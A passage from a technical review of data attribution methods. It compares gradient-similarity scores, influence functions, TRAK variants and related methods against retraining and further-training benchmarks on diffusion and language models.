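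The CIFAR-10 column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Lin, Tao and colleagues used one retrained model per subset for CIFAR-10 and three for the other data sets in the table. They warn that using only one may make the scores less accurate. In the previous section's example, going from three seeds to one would lower the highest possible correlation from 0.89 to 0.75. Noise of that size would explain only a small part of the drop in Grad-Dot's score from CIFAR-2 to CIFAR-10, although the real noise may be larger.

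### A good score from a method that never sees the model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) took the comparison with pixels further in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*. Their method, NDA, cuts the training images and the query image into small overlapping patches and scores a training image by how closely its best-matching patches resemble those in the query. It uses no gradients or parameters, so it gives the same scores for every model trained on the data.

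Zhao and colleagues tested NDA on models trained on 64 random halves of the data. On held-out CIFAR-2 images, NDA had an LDS of 0.249, compared with 0.051 for Grad-Dot and 0.114 for TRAK. These baseline figures are identical to the 10-timestep results of Lin, Tao and colleagues, so they aren't independent evidence that gradient similarity does badly. They also understate TRAK's score, which is 0.236 with 100 timesteps. NDA had another advantage because Zhao and colleagues chose its patch sizes by their LDS on the held-out images. On generated images, where they did no further tuning, NDA and the 100-timestep TRAK both scored 0.159.

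Results were similar on a third data set, 5,000 photographs of celebrities, with a larger network of 118.8 million parameters. The LDS on held-out images was 0.038 for Grad-Dot, 0.037 for GradSim, 0.051 for TracIn, 0.113 for TRAK, 0.169 for NDA and 0.228 for D-TRAK.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest for each of 60 generated images, retrained, and generated each image again from the same starting noise. The median distance between the old and new CIFAR-2 images was 8.43 for NDA, which uses patch similarity, 7.68 for the gradient-based D-TRAK, and 6.68 for CLIP similarity, which compares images using a separate vision model. On this measure, the images NDA ranked highest mattered at least as much as those D-TRAK ranked highest. Removing D-TRAK's images had a slightly larger effect when CLIP was used to measure the similarity of the old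 and new images.

So in these data sets, an analyst can use the images alone to predict much of the effect of removing some of them from training. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method has detected anything specific to the trained model. LDS is still a fair test of prediction, and Grad-Dot fails it on the photographs even though it uses the model.

### Why a function other than the loss can predict the loss better

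D-TRAK is Zheng and colleagues' version of TRAK for diffusion models. They found that the scores improved when they replaced the loss with functions that seem less relevant. One of these is the average squared size of the predicted noise, which doesn't depend on the noise actually added. This changes the gradients of both the query and the training images. With 100 timesteps, D-TRAK's LDS is 0.05 to 0.10 higher than TRAK's on the four data sets in the table.

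This is surprising because the quantity measured after retraining is still the ordinary loss, yet the gradient of another function predicts it better than the loss's own gradient does.

Lin, Tao and colleagues argue that the loss is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The loss compares the model's prediction with the true noise, so two different predictions can have the same loss. For example, if the true noise is 0 and the prediction moves from +1 to −1, the loss is 1 both times. Similarly, a model that used to draw a cat might draw a dog after being retrained without cat pictures, with little change in its loss.

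In one test, a CIFAR-2 model generated 60 images, and a model retrained without 1,000 random training images generated them again. The distance between the old and new images had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in the loss and 0.485 with the change in the predicted noise.

That explains why someone interested in the images should prefer the predicted noise as a query, but it doesn't fully explain the LDS results, which rank subsets by the loss. Noise in the gradients is probably part of the reason. The loss gradient is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by its remaining error, and much of that error is random noise the network could not have predicted. Charpiat and colleagues gave a similar reason for comparing output gradients in networks trained on noisy labels. Using the squared size of the prediction instead of the loss replaces the error in this product with the prediction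 itself, which is more regular.

If noise is the reason for the alternative function's advantage, the advantage should shrink when each gradient uses more timesteps. On all four data sets, D-TRAK's lead over TRAK does shrink, from between 0.12 and 0.15 with 10 timesteps to between 0.05 and 0.10 with 100.

DAS, proposed by Lin, Tao and colleagues, leads D-TRAK by another 0.08 to 0.13. DAS uses the whole predicted noise instead of a single number, but it also weights each training image by its remaining error, corrects for leverage, and squares the result, so the gain can't be attributed to the query function alone. A squared score is never negative, so DAS can't distinguish helpful images from harmful ones. Its high LDS suggests that this distinction matters little for these models, perhaps because most training images that strongly affect a query's loss help lower it.

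### When the query is a property of the whole model

The query can also be too far from what the analyst wants to know. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, asked how much each contributor of data had improved an image generator as a whole. They studied three cases:

- the quality of images from a model trained on 20 classes of photographs, with each class treated as one contributor
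- the demographic diversity of faces from a model trained on pictures of 50 celebrities
- the aesthetic quality of paintings from a model trained on the work of 258 artists

They retrained on 100 random halves of the contributors and repeated the test with two more sets of 100. Gradient similarity, averaged over each contributor's images, had an LDS of 0.06 for image quality, −0.18 for diversity and 0.00 for aesthetics. The 0.06 may be a misprint, since CLIP similarity has the same value and margin of error. The preconditioned methods did no better overall. TRAK scored 0.08, 0.03 and −0.08, and D-TRAK scored 0.11, −0.27 and 0.11.

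These figures measure something different from the LDS for single images. The gradient scores describe the loss on images that the model generated, and there is no reason to expect a contributor who lowers that loss to also make the images more diverse. A better preconditioner can't fix that mismatch. For aesthetics, averaging the aesthetic scores of an artist's own paintings gave an LDS of 0.25, which was higher than any gradient method achieved.

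True leave-one-out effects, measured by removing each contributor in turn, also scored poorly in two of the three cases. Their LDS was 0.31 for image quality, but −0.01 for diversity and 0.04 for aesthetics. With 50 or 258 contributors, removing one has a smaller effect, and the others may supply similar images.

Lin, Lu and colleagues did best with Shapley values, which they estimated by removing many combinations of contributors. To make this computationally feasible, they deleted many of the model's parameters and briefly fine-tuned the smaller model on each combination. The resulting scores reached 0.61, 0.26 and 0.61. This approach measures the property of interest directly on each fine-tuned model, so its success isn't evidence that gradients could do the same with better processing.

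### Language models: leaving out a whole corpus

Isonuma and Titov removed whole data sets instead of single documents. Besides the fine-tuning test on T5-XL described earlier, they trained a language model with 125 million parameters on eight collections of text, including books, news and Wikipedia, then retrained it with each collection left out in turn. They trained every model for 40,000 steps so that removing a large collection would not also shorten the training.

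The queries were the model's losses on toxic sentences, sentences with gender bias, and false answers to questions. Isonuma and Titov used two mixtures of text, one with equal amounts from each collection and one with unequal amounts.

The paper's own method, UnTrac, starts from the finished model and "unlearns" a collection of training texts by training the model to increase its loss on them. The score is the resulting change in the query's loss. UnTrac-Inv instead unlearns the query texts and measures the loss on each collection, so it needs only one unlearning run, however many collections there are.

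The table gives each method's correlation with the effects of retraining. The fine-tuning column uses correlations calculated here from the average scores that Isonuma and Titov report, and combines their two sets of tasks. The other columns average the results for the three kinds of query.

| Method | Fine-tuning, four sets | Pretraining, equal amounts | Pretraining, unequal amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
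| Grad-Dot | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| GradSim | 0.90 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| TracIn | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Influence function, Arnoldi | 0.76 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Influence function, LiSSA | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| UnTrac | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

On average, GradSim was about as accurate as UnTrac in the fine-tuning test but much less accurate in the pretraining test. Results varied widely between queries. With unequal amounts of training data, Grad-Dot had a correlation of 0.45 for biased sentences and −0.52 for false answers.

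The toxic sentences were the hardest case because the collections differed most in their true effects. Two of them, a set of web pages and a set of books, mattered much more than the others, but the existing methods gave all the collections similar scores. With equal amounts of text, Grad-Dot's correlation was −0.12 and UnTrac's was 0.42.

All these correlations are uncertain. With only eight collections, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.38 when the true value is zero, and Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that such results can't be statistically significant. They tried to make the results more reliable by dividing the queries into groups and averaging the correlations, but every group relies on the same retrained models. Their error ranges come from scoring different samples of the training text, so these ranges exclude noise from retraining.

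The influence functions here are also weak examples of preconditioned methods. Isonuma and Titov estimated the Hessian from 256 training examples and ran LiSSA for only 10 iterations, compared with Koh and Liang's 5,000. The poor LiSSA results therefore don't show how well a method such as EK-FAC would have done.

UnTrac provides some evidence about preconditioning itself, because its results depend on the optimiser used for unlearning. For toxic sentences with equal amounts of text, Adam and RMSProp, which both rescale each parameter's gradient, gave a correlation of 0.42. Plain gradient descent gave −0.15, close to Grad-Dot's −0.12. But Isonuma and Titov kept the learning rate fixed when they changed the optimiser. A rate that suits Adam may be far too small for plain gradient descent, so unlearning may hardly have changed the model. They also found that a single unlearning step worked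 poorly even with Adam, which suggests that UnTrac needs several steps as well as a suitable preconditioner.

Isonuma and Titov left TRAK out of their comparison because, they say, it needs tens of retrained models and the original TRAK paper tested only fine-tuning. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about what averaging over retrained models would add in pretraining.

### Language models: leaving out selected text

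Before testing any attribution scores, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to confirm what a model had learned from a group of sentences. They removed every sentence with a chosen grammatical feature, such as a reflexive pronoun, or every sentence linked to a chosen fact. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without those sentences, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. A query counted only if the model trained with the sentences preferred the correct version, such as "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself", and the model trained without them did not.

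The retraining test shows that the removed sentences, as a group, affected the model's result on the query, so a good method should rank many of them highly. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the top-ranked sentences for GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC were relevant on average, but did not always contain the feature or fact itself. Sentences that lack it aren't necessarily ranking errors, because a model can learn a grammatical rule partly from related constructions, and the retraining test doesn't measure the effect of each sentence separately.

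Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested individual passages more directly in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method, DABGO, starts with a text the model has generated. It trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make that text more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. The score of a training passage is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

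For small steps, DABGO is another gradient comparison. The two copies differ by a step along the query's gradient, rescaled by an approximate inverse Fisher matrix that ignores interactions between parameters. The difference in a passage's loss is therefore roughly proportional to the inner product of the passage's gradient and the rescaled query gradient. Like UnTrac-Inv, DABGO avoids computing a gradient for every training passage. It takes the absolute value of the loss difference, so passages that made the generated text less likely can also rank highly.

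Berdoz and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on two million tokens of literature. They compared DABGO with TrackStar, BM25 (a standard keyword search) and Gecko (which compares numerical representations of texts). For four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest, up to 0.6 per cent of the data, and trained new models from scratch. At every group size, removing DABGO's passages raised the average loss on the generated texts the most.

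Four texts are too few for a precise comparison, and the way Berdoz and colleagues divided the data may have affected the result. Their passages were 256 tokens long and began every 128 tokens, so removing one passage usually left its words in its neighbours. A method that ranked overlapping passages together would therefore remove their text completely, while one that chose equally good but scattered passages would remove much less. The comparison also omits plain Grad-Dot and GradSim, so it doesn't show how much of DABGO's advantage comes from its preconditioner, taking several steps, or ignoring the sign.

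## Tests against further training of the finished model

Grad-Dot and influence functions use only the finished model, so there is no obvious reason they should predict how a new model would turn out. Wei and colleagues therefore train the finished model further without a given example to measure how sensitive it is to that example. They test the methods against this sensitivity instead of the example's contribution to the original run.

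Sensitivity and contribution can differ completely. The one-parameter model in the section on TracIn was trained on two copies of the same example until w reached 1. At that point both copies have a gradient of zero, so training the model further without them leaves w at 1. By this measure, the model isn't sensitive to them. But a new model trained without them would stay at w = 0, so the two copies together contributed everything the original model learned.

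If a model has only one best fit, retraining and further training both reach it, wherever they start. For the small data set, the effect of further training therefore approaches the leave-one-out effect. The two most important examples swap ranks as training continues.

### Why the order flips after seven steps

Further training starts from the fitted weights (1, 1) at a learning rate of 0.05. The gradients of all four examples cancel, so training on all of them leaves the query's prediction at 2. When one example is left out, any change in the prediction is due to its absence.

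Without A, only B acts on w₁, which heads for 2/3. B's curvature is 9, so each step covers 0.05 × 9, or 45 per cent, of the remaining distance. Without C, w₂ heads for 0, but D's curvature is only 1 and each step covers 5 per cent. After K steps the prediction has changed by

- −(1/3)(1 − 0.55ᴷ) without A
- −(1 − 0.95ᴷ) without C

The last three columns below give the cosine between each method's scores for all four examples and the actual changes. A cosine of 1 means the scores are exactly proportional to the changes.

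| Steps | Change without A | Change without C | Grad-Dot | GradSim | Influence function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.150 | −0.050 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.317 | −0.226 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 7 | −0.328 | −0.302 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | −0.331 | −0.337 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 20 | −0.333 | −0.642 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Limit | −1/3 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Grad-Dot is perfectly accurate at first and gets worse with more training steps, while the influence function does the reverse and overtakes it between steps 7 and 8. GradSim does best around then, because on these four examples it is proportional to an influence function with a damping of 6.

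So the length of further training decides which method looks best, even in a linear model with no noise.

### From retraining to the influence function in five changes

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tried to find out why influence functions predict retraining so badly in neural networks. They went from retraining to the influence estimate by changing one thing at a time:

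1. Start from the finished parameters instead of the original random ones (the warm-start gap).
2. Penalise movement away from the finished parameters, as damping does (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the training loss with a penalty on changing the model's outputs, so that the model doesn't move merely because it trains for longer (the non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the resulting problem with its linear approximation around the finished model (the linearisation error).
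5. Solve that approximation with an iterative method that stops early (the solver error).

The third change produces the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the target that Grosse and colleagues later used for large language models. For the removal of example i from a set of n, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ D(f(θ, xⱼ), f(θˢ, xⱼ)) − (1/n) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the finished parameters and D for the Bregman divergence. To compute D, take the loss at the new output and subtract what a straight line drawn from the old output would predict. D is zero if the output hasn't changed. The middle term favours a higher loss on example i, which imitates its removal.

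Without damping, the first three changes make no difference in the small data set. The PBRF gives −1/3 for A and −1 for C, the same values as retraining. The influence function's scores are half that size, and this error comes entirely from linearisation.

Bae and colleagues found the opposite in neural networks. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each data set. After each removal, they trained with each objective for half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original run and compared the resulting models' outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distance between outputs before and after each change.

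| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small fully connected network, clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, digits | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
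| Two-layer transformer, text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three parts are far larger than the last two in nearly every network. Bae and colleagues call these three gaps rather than errors because each reflects a different definition of influence. But the distances don't measure how much each gap affects the ranking of examples. Longer training, for instance, can change the outputs by a similar amount whichever example is missing, which increases the distance without changing the ranking.

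The next table gives the rank correlation between the influence function's predictions and the measured changes in test loss on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the finished model | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
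| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.23 when the true value is zero, so none of the correlations for retraining from scratch can be distinguished from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance. For LeNet, the ordinary correlation with the PBRF is 0.93 but the rank correlation is 0.52, which suggests that the influence function predicted a few large effects correctly but ranked many small ones in the wrong order.

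Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, and reject Basu, Pope and Feizi's claim that they are inherently fragile. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective tailored to influence functions. The criticism is fair, because the PBRF has the same starting point, damping and curvature as the influence function. Close agreement between the two therefore shows that the linear approximation works and the solver is accurate, but not that an analyst should care about the PBRF.

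In an appendix, Bae and colleagues also tested influence functions against a more conventional target. They trained the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. Across four data sets, the ordinary correlation between this difference and the influence-function estimates was 0.52 to 0.92. It was only 0.05 to 0.44 when they didn't subtract the run on all the data. Much of the apparent failure of influence functions therefore came from counting the effect of longer training as an effect of the example.

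### How quickly the predictions fade

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examine five assumptions behind influence functions and TracIn. They argue that four can be repaired, including the assumption that the loss is convex. The fifth is that a small change in an example's weight changes the final parameters by a proportionally small amount.

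To see how this assumption can fail, compare two runs that differ only by a weight change of ε. The different weight pushes the parameters slightly apart at every step. The gradients then differ as well, because each run computes them at different parameters, and this can push the runs further apart. If A is the fastest rate at which gradients change with the parameters, C limits the direct effect of the weight change, and S is the sum of the learning rates so far, the distance between the runs is at most

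Cε S (1 + e^(2AS))

The bound grows exponentially with the amount of training. For the small data set, it greatly overestimates the distance, which levels off because positive curvature pulls the parameters towards a fixed point. But a network can also have directions of negative curvature, in which a displacement grows. In one ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was only about 0.0001.

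In experiments that continued training BERT and a ResNet with extra weight on 16 examples, the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 per unit of summed learning rate in the slower phase. At BERT's original learning rate of 0.00001, the distance would double roughly every 500 to 2,300 steps.

They then tested the scores themselves. From a saved checkpoint, they trained further with less weight on one of 32 training examples, using the same batches as in an unchanged run, and recorded the difference in loss on 16 test examples after every step. They repeated this nine times with different examples. For BERT, the correlation between TracIn scores and the loss differences was high after a few steps, but soon fell to around zero and fluctuated there. For the ResNet, it peaked at only 0.3 and declined more slowly.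 TracIn's predictions for BERT also held for more steps with plain gradient descent than with Adam. Adding up scores from three checkpoints didn't improve the predictions.

This test changed the model's weights by far more than removing an example would. Schioppa and colleagues subtracted a hundredth of the chosen image's loss from the loss of every batch. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images normally contributes about 1/50,000 of the training loss, so the ResNet was in effect being trained to do worse on the chosen image. The larger change makes the effect easier to measure, but it may also make a linear prediction fail sooner than it would for a real removal.

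Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers should not test influence scores against retraining from scratch, and should report the scores' accuracy as a function of the number of further training steps. They also propose using the scores to correct a wrong prediction, which needs only a short training run. They find the 50 training examples that most support the prediction, change their labels to the correct answer, and train for up to 50 steps with extra weight on them. With BERT, this method corrected many more errors than relabelling random examples from the same class. With the ResNet, where the scores predicted loss changes less well, it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average.

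### Further training with and without an example

Wei and colleagues turn further training into a general yardstick. With Δ for the parameter change from further training on all the data and Δ₋ᵢ for the change without example i, the target is

aᵢ = average over seeds of [ q(θ + Δ₋ᵢ) − q(θ + Δ) ]

The second term removes the effect of further training alone. Suppose training on the small data set had stopped early, at weights (1, 0.5), where the query's prediction is 1.5. One more step without D raises the prediction by 0.075. A step on all four examples would have raised it by 0.05, so leaving out D accounts for only 0.025 of the increase. Grad-Dot predicts the same 0.025 at those weights.

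Averaging over seeds removes the influence of any particular order of the data. To make the result depend even less on the order, Wei and colleagues subtract 1/n of the example's loss from every batch instead of deleting the example from its own batch. This roughly cancels the example's normal weight over a full pass through the data.

They tested eight methods on six data sets, with 100 seeds for every example left out.

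| Data set | Task | Model | Original epochs | Further epochs | Examples left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete | Strength of concrete | Small network | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Energy | Energy efficiency of buildings | Small network | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| FICO | Credit risk | Small network | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Folktables | Income above $50,000 | Small network | 100 | 25 | 100 |
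| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 19 | 1 | 50 |

The small networks have two hidden layers of 128 units. BERT was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and all the other models with plain gradient descent. Further training used a tenth of the original learning rate and took about 1,000 GPU-hours for BERT alone.

Wei and colleagues tested Grad-Dot, GradSim, DataInf, EK-FAC, TRAK with a single model, conjugate gradients, and two versions of LiSSA, one with the Gauss-Newton matrix and one with the true Hessian. Conjugate gradients is another way to apply the inverse Hessian without storing it, but it was too slow for the photographs and reviews. For each test example, they calculated the cosine between a method's scores and the measured effects, then averaged over the test examples. Rank correlations gave similar results.

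Grad-Dot was among the methods with the best agreement at the start, but its agreement declined as training continued, at a rate that varied between data sets. GradSim followed the same pattern and was generally a little worse. Agreement also declined for DataInf, whose scores are nearly proportional to Grad-Dot's, though it usually stayed slightly higher.

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix were steadier, and sometimes improved with more training. On Folktables, conjugate gradients eventually overtook the first-order methods. But neither matched the first-order methods' best agreement within the training lengths tested. LiSSA was consistently worse with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA on Folktables, the photographs and the reviews, but worse on the other three data sets. TRAK did badly throughout, but it normally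 averages over many models, which this test didn't allow.

Averaging over more seeds raised the best agreement in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. The patterns were broadly similar when the small networks were trained further with Adam. But the first-order methods peaked on Folktables only after a few epochs, and the steadier influence functions also decayed on Concrete and Energy.

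Agreement was much lower on the photographs and reviews. In the reviews, nearly all the measured effects were close to zero, with one or two large values at each end. The same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the largest effects on nearly every test sentence. A method that is wrong about those two can therefore get a low cosine even if it estimates the other 48 accurately.

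Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient scores with retraining from scratch on Concrete and Energy, and found almost no agreement at any length of training. Noise in the retrained models may account for some of the disagreement, but the scores agreed much better with further training on the same data.

### How far the test favours first-order scores

Wei and colleagues criticise the PBRF for resembling influence functions, but their own target resembles Grad-Dot when further training is short. Subtracting 1/n of an example's loss from every batch changes the first step of plain gradient descent by exactly η∇ℓᵢ/n, whatever else is in the batch. After that step, the query's value should therefore differ by almost exactly Grad-Dot times η/n. High agreement at the start mostly confirms this derivation, so the more informative result is how long the agreement lasts.

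This makes the low agreement on photographs more surprising, since the ResNet was also trained with plain gradient descent. Random cropping and flipping during training could be part of the reason, because the gradient of a cropped image differs from that of the original.

The way Wei and colleagues adjust for further training could also matter. On some data sets, subtracting the result of the run on all the data left a bias that shifted all the scores together and changed from epoch to epoch. For the main results, they instead subtracted the average over the left-out examples. This removes the bias, but also any effect those examples share. The measured scores therefore add up to zero even if every example helps the query, whereas gradient scores don't have to add up to zero.

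Damping affects the comparison with influence functions. With very large damping, an influence function is proportional to Grad-Dot, so with the best damping it can't do worse than Grad-Dot at any length of training. Wei and colleagues used a damping of 0.01 for conjugate gradients and LiSSA because it gave better agreement with further training than 0.001 did. They report that agreement kept rising with more damping and that further tuning might help.

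Training for K steps at learning rate η corresponds roughly to a damping of 1/(ηK) on the average loss. On Concrete, where the learning rate was 0.03 and the data set has about 1,000 examples, a damping of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,300 steps, or 400 of the 500 epochs. On FICO and Folktables, where the rate was 0.0001, it corresponds to a million steps, many times more than the experiment ran. The influence functions were therefore predicting the effects of long runs, while the test began with short ones. A fairer comparison would choose the damping separately for each run length and might show a much smaller gap. However, influence functions did not match Grad-Dot's early peak even on Concrete, where the damping was appropriate for the later epochs.

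Wei and colleagues say that the results leave "something to be desired". They accept that the agreement may be good only for first-order methods after limited training, and perhaps not at all for photographs and reviews. They also do not settle how much further training to use. With too little, the effect may be too small to measure, and with too much, the result may no longer describe the original model. A model that already fits an example almost perfectly may show little sensitivity to it, however long the further training lasts.

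One check suggests that further training does measure something useful. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of a fifth of the chosen training examples and tested whether the measured effects could identify the flipped ones. They calculated the probability that a flipped example ranks ahead of an unflipped one, which is 0.5 by chance. After one epoch of further training, this probability was 0.995 for the film reviews and 0.76 for FICO, but only 0.63 for Folktables.

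### What Grad-Dot misses in the first hundred steps

Grad-Dot's predictions could become less accurate for two reasons. The effect of an example may stop being proportional to its weight, as Schioppa and colleagues argue. Or the effect may remain proportional while Grad-Dot gets the proportions wrong, because it doesn't account for how later steps alter an early change. The second reason alone explains why the order of A and C flips in the small data set.

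*MathaMAGICal* provides evidence for the second reason in a language model with 152 million parameters. The experiment continued training for 100 steps from several checkpoints and tested how well attribution scores predicted the effect of changing the data. Scores from the exact derivative through those steps had an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99, while Grad-Dot scores from a single checkpoint had an LDS close to zero. A derivative can only predict effects that are roughly proportional to the change in the data's weight, so the effects must still have been roughly proportional over 100 steps. Grad-Dot failed because it didn't account for the training steps after the checkpoint.

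The problem that Schioppa and colleagues describe appears over much longer runs. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative through the full run grew too large for the computer to represent. When its size was limited, the LDS reached only 0.17 to 0.22.

Grad-Dot ignores the optimiser. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) compares scores that follow each training step as AdamW would take it with scores that assume plain gradient descent. Both are meant to predict the effect of leaving an example out of the same training run. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with this effect by 10 per cent to more than 300 per cent across four models, the largest of them Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Schioppa and colleagues had found that rescaling BERT's gradients with Adam's preconditioner made TracIn's predictions worse, but they applied this correction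 at a single checkpoint and didn't follow the optimiser through training.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on models of up to seven billion parameters. They continued pretraining each model on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, which takes only 16 steps at a batch size of 32, and compared attribution scores for 50 of the passages with measured changes in loss. Because the added training is so short, the test is practical even for models that are too expensive to retrain.

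A score that follows one run closely may not apply to another. In *MathaMAGICal*, rankings of individual blocks of training data predicted the effects of changes within their own run. But when the seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the rankings of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the originals. Only the patterns for whole families of data carried over. Wei and colleagues average over 100 seeds, which would remove most of what is specific to a single run, so a method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

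## What gradient similarity responds to in language models

Retraining large language models is rarely practical, so researchers more often rank the training texts against a query and check whether the top texts are the ones they expected, such as those that use the same skill or state the same fact. This tests whether the method retrieves relevant texts, which aren't necessarily influential.

### The same questions in different answer formats

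LESS claims that choosing fine-tuning data by the cosine between gradients finds examples of the reasoning a task requires, not just examples with similar surface features. Other researchers reported that gradients mostly reflect the format of the answer. Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the disagreement because their format and content are usually correlated. Tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple choice, for example, so a score that responded only to format would appear to respond to knowledge.

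*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates form from content by rewriting the same questions in different formats. The experiment takes five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of computer code, and puts each into seven answer formats. Two formats require a binary judgement (True/False or Yes/No), four require a choice between four options (A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d), and one requires the answer in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. This produces 35 data sets of 64 examples each.

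For any two data sets, the experiment averages the cosine between loss gradients over all pairs of examples. The loss covers only the answer, and the gradients exclude the word-embedding and output layers so that the similarity doesn't come from shared answer words.

Noise in individual gradients pulls these averages towards zero. The experiment corrects for this by dividing the average cosine between two data sets by the geometric mean of the average cosines within them. If the averages are 0.25 within one data set, 0.16 within the other and 0.08 between them, the corrected value is 0.08/√(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.4. This value measures how well the average gradients of the two data sets align. Two typical examples, one from each set, are much less alike, since the average cosine between such pairs is only 0.08.

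The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same class of format, and near zero for the same benchmark in different classes. The 280 pairs of data sets that shared neither a benchmark nor a class averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining to the finished chat model. Repeated answer words can't fully explain the pattern, because the 0.4 figure includes pairs such as mathematics questions answered with A–D and science questions answered with 1–4.

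The design favours format, though. In six of the seven formats, the model trains only on a very short answer such as "B" or "True". When a mathematics problem becomes multiple choice, the answer that produces the gradient contains no worked reasoning. If gradients carry information about reasoning skills, it is more likely to appear with long worked answers, which this experiment doesn't include. Averaging over all pairs also captures only what the examples in a benchmark have in common, so it could miss a strong match between one question and the one training example that answers it.

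### What LESS selects

The same paper analyses the data that LESS selected for three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems; and TydiQA, a set of short-answer questions in several languages. For each benchmark, LESS selected 13,533 examples from a pool of 270,679 that contained no data from the benchmark. The paper sorts the examples by answer format using a set of rules, which matched manual labels on 27 of 30 examples.

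Enrichment is a format's share of the selection divided by its share of the pool. The last column multiplies the two columns before it.

| Target | Its own format | Share of pool | Enrichment | Implied share of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | about 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 | about 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | about 48% |

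LESS selected more examples in the target's format in every case. The figure for BBH depends on the labelling rules, and falls to 1.7 if every example from the pool's chain-of-thought source counts as a chain of thought.

Even so, only about 3 per cent of the examples selected for MMLU have a letter as the answer. The larger change is in length. Long answers make up two-thirds of the pool but only about a seventh of the selection. LESS may therefore be matching the length of the answer at least as much as its exact format. Some of the enrichment could also come from content, since the pool's multiple-choice questions probably cover subjects similar to MMLU's.

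*Form Over Content* acknowledges that training data in the right format often improves benchmark results. If the query is the loss on the answer "B", training on other questions with letter answers may well lower that loss. If it does, a high score for those questions is correct. The results undermine the claim that a high score indicates a shared skill, but they don't show that the score is a poor estimate of influence. In practice, a selection method that works when format and content are correlated may fail on a pool where they aren't.

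### Why learned facts leave weak gradients

Yu and colleagues asked whether gradient scores can find the documents that taught a model a particular fact. Their benchmark, CATT, uses invented facts that a model can't have learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, on two kinds of fact.

In the first task, a made-up function such as f7 always returns the same made-up answer, v7. Documents of 109 to 170 words state this in different styles, including tutorials and test code. The query is "The output of f7(67) is", wording that none of the documents use. In the second task, invented rules assign everyday objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, based on a single property. The queries describe new objects with new combinations of properties.

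Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents that state each fact. For the functions, they also tested the effect of distractors, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". A distractor has the same wording as the query and ends in the same answer, but is about a different function. They measured success by recall, which is the share of the N documents stating a fact that appear in the top N of the ranking.

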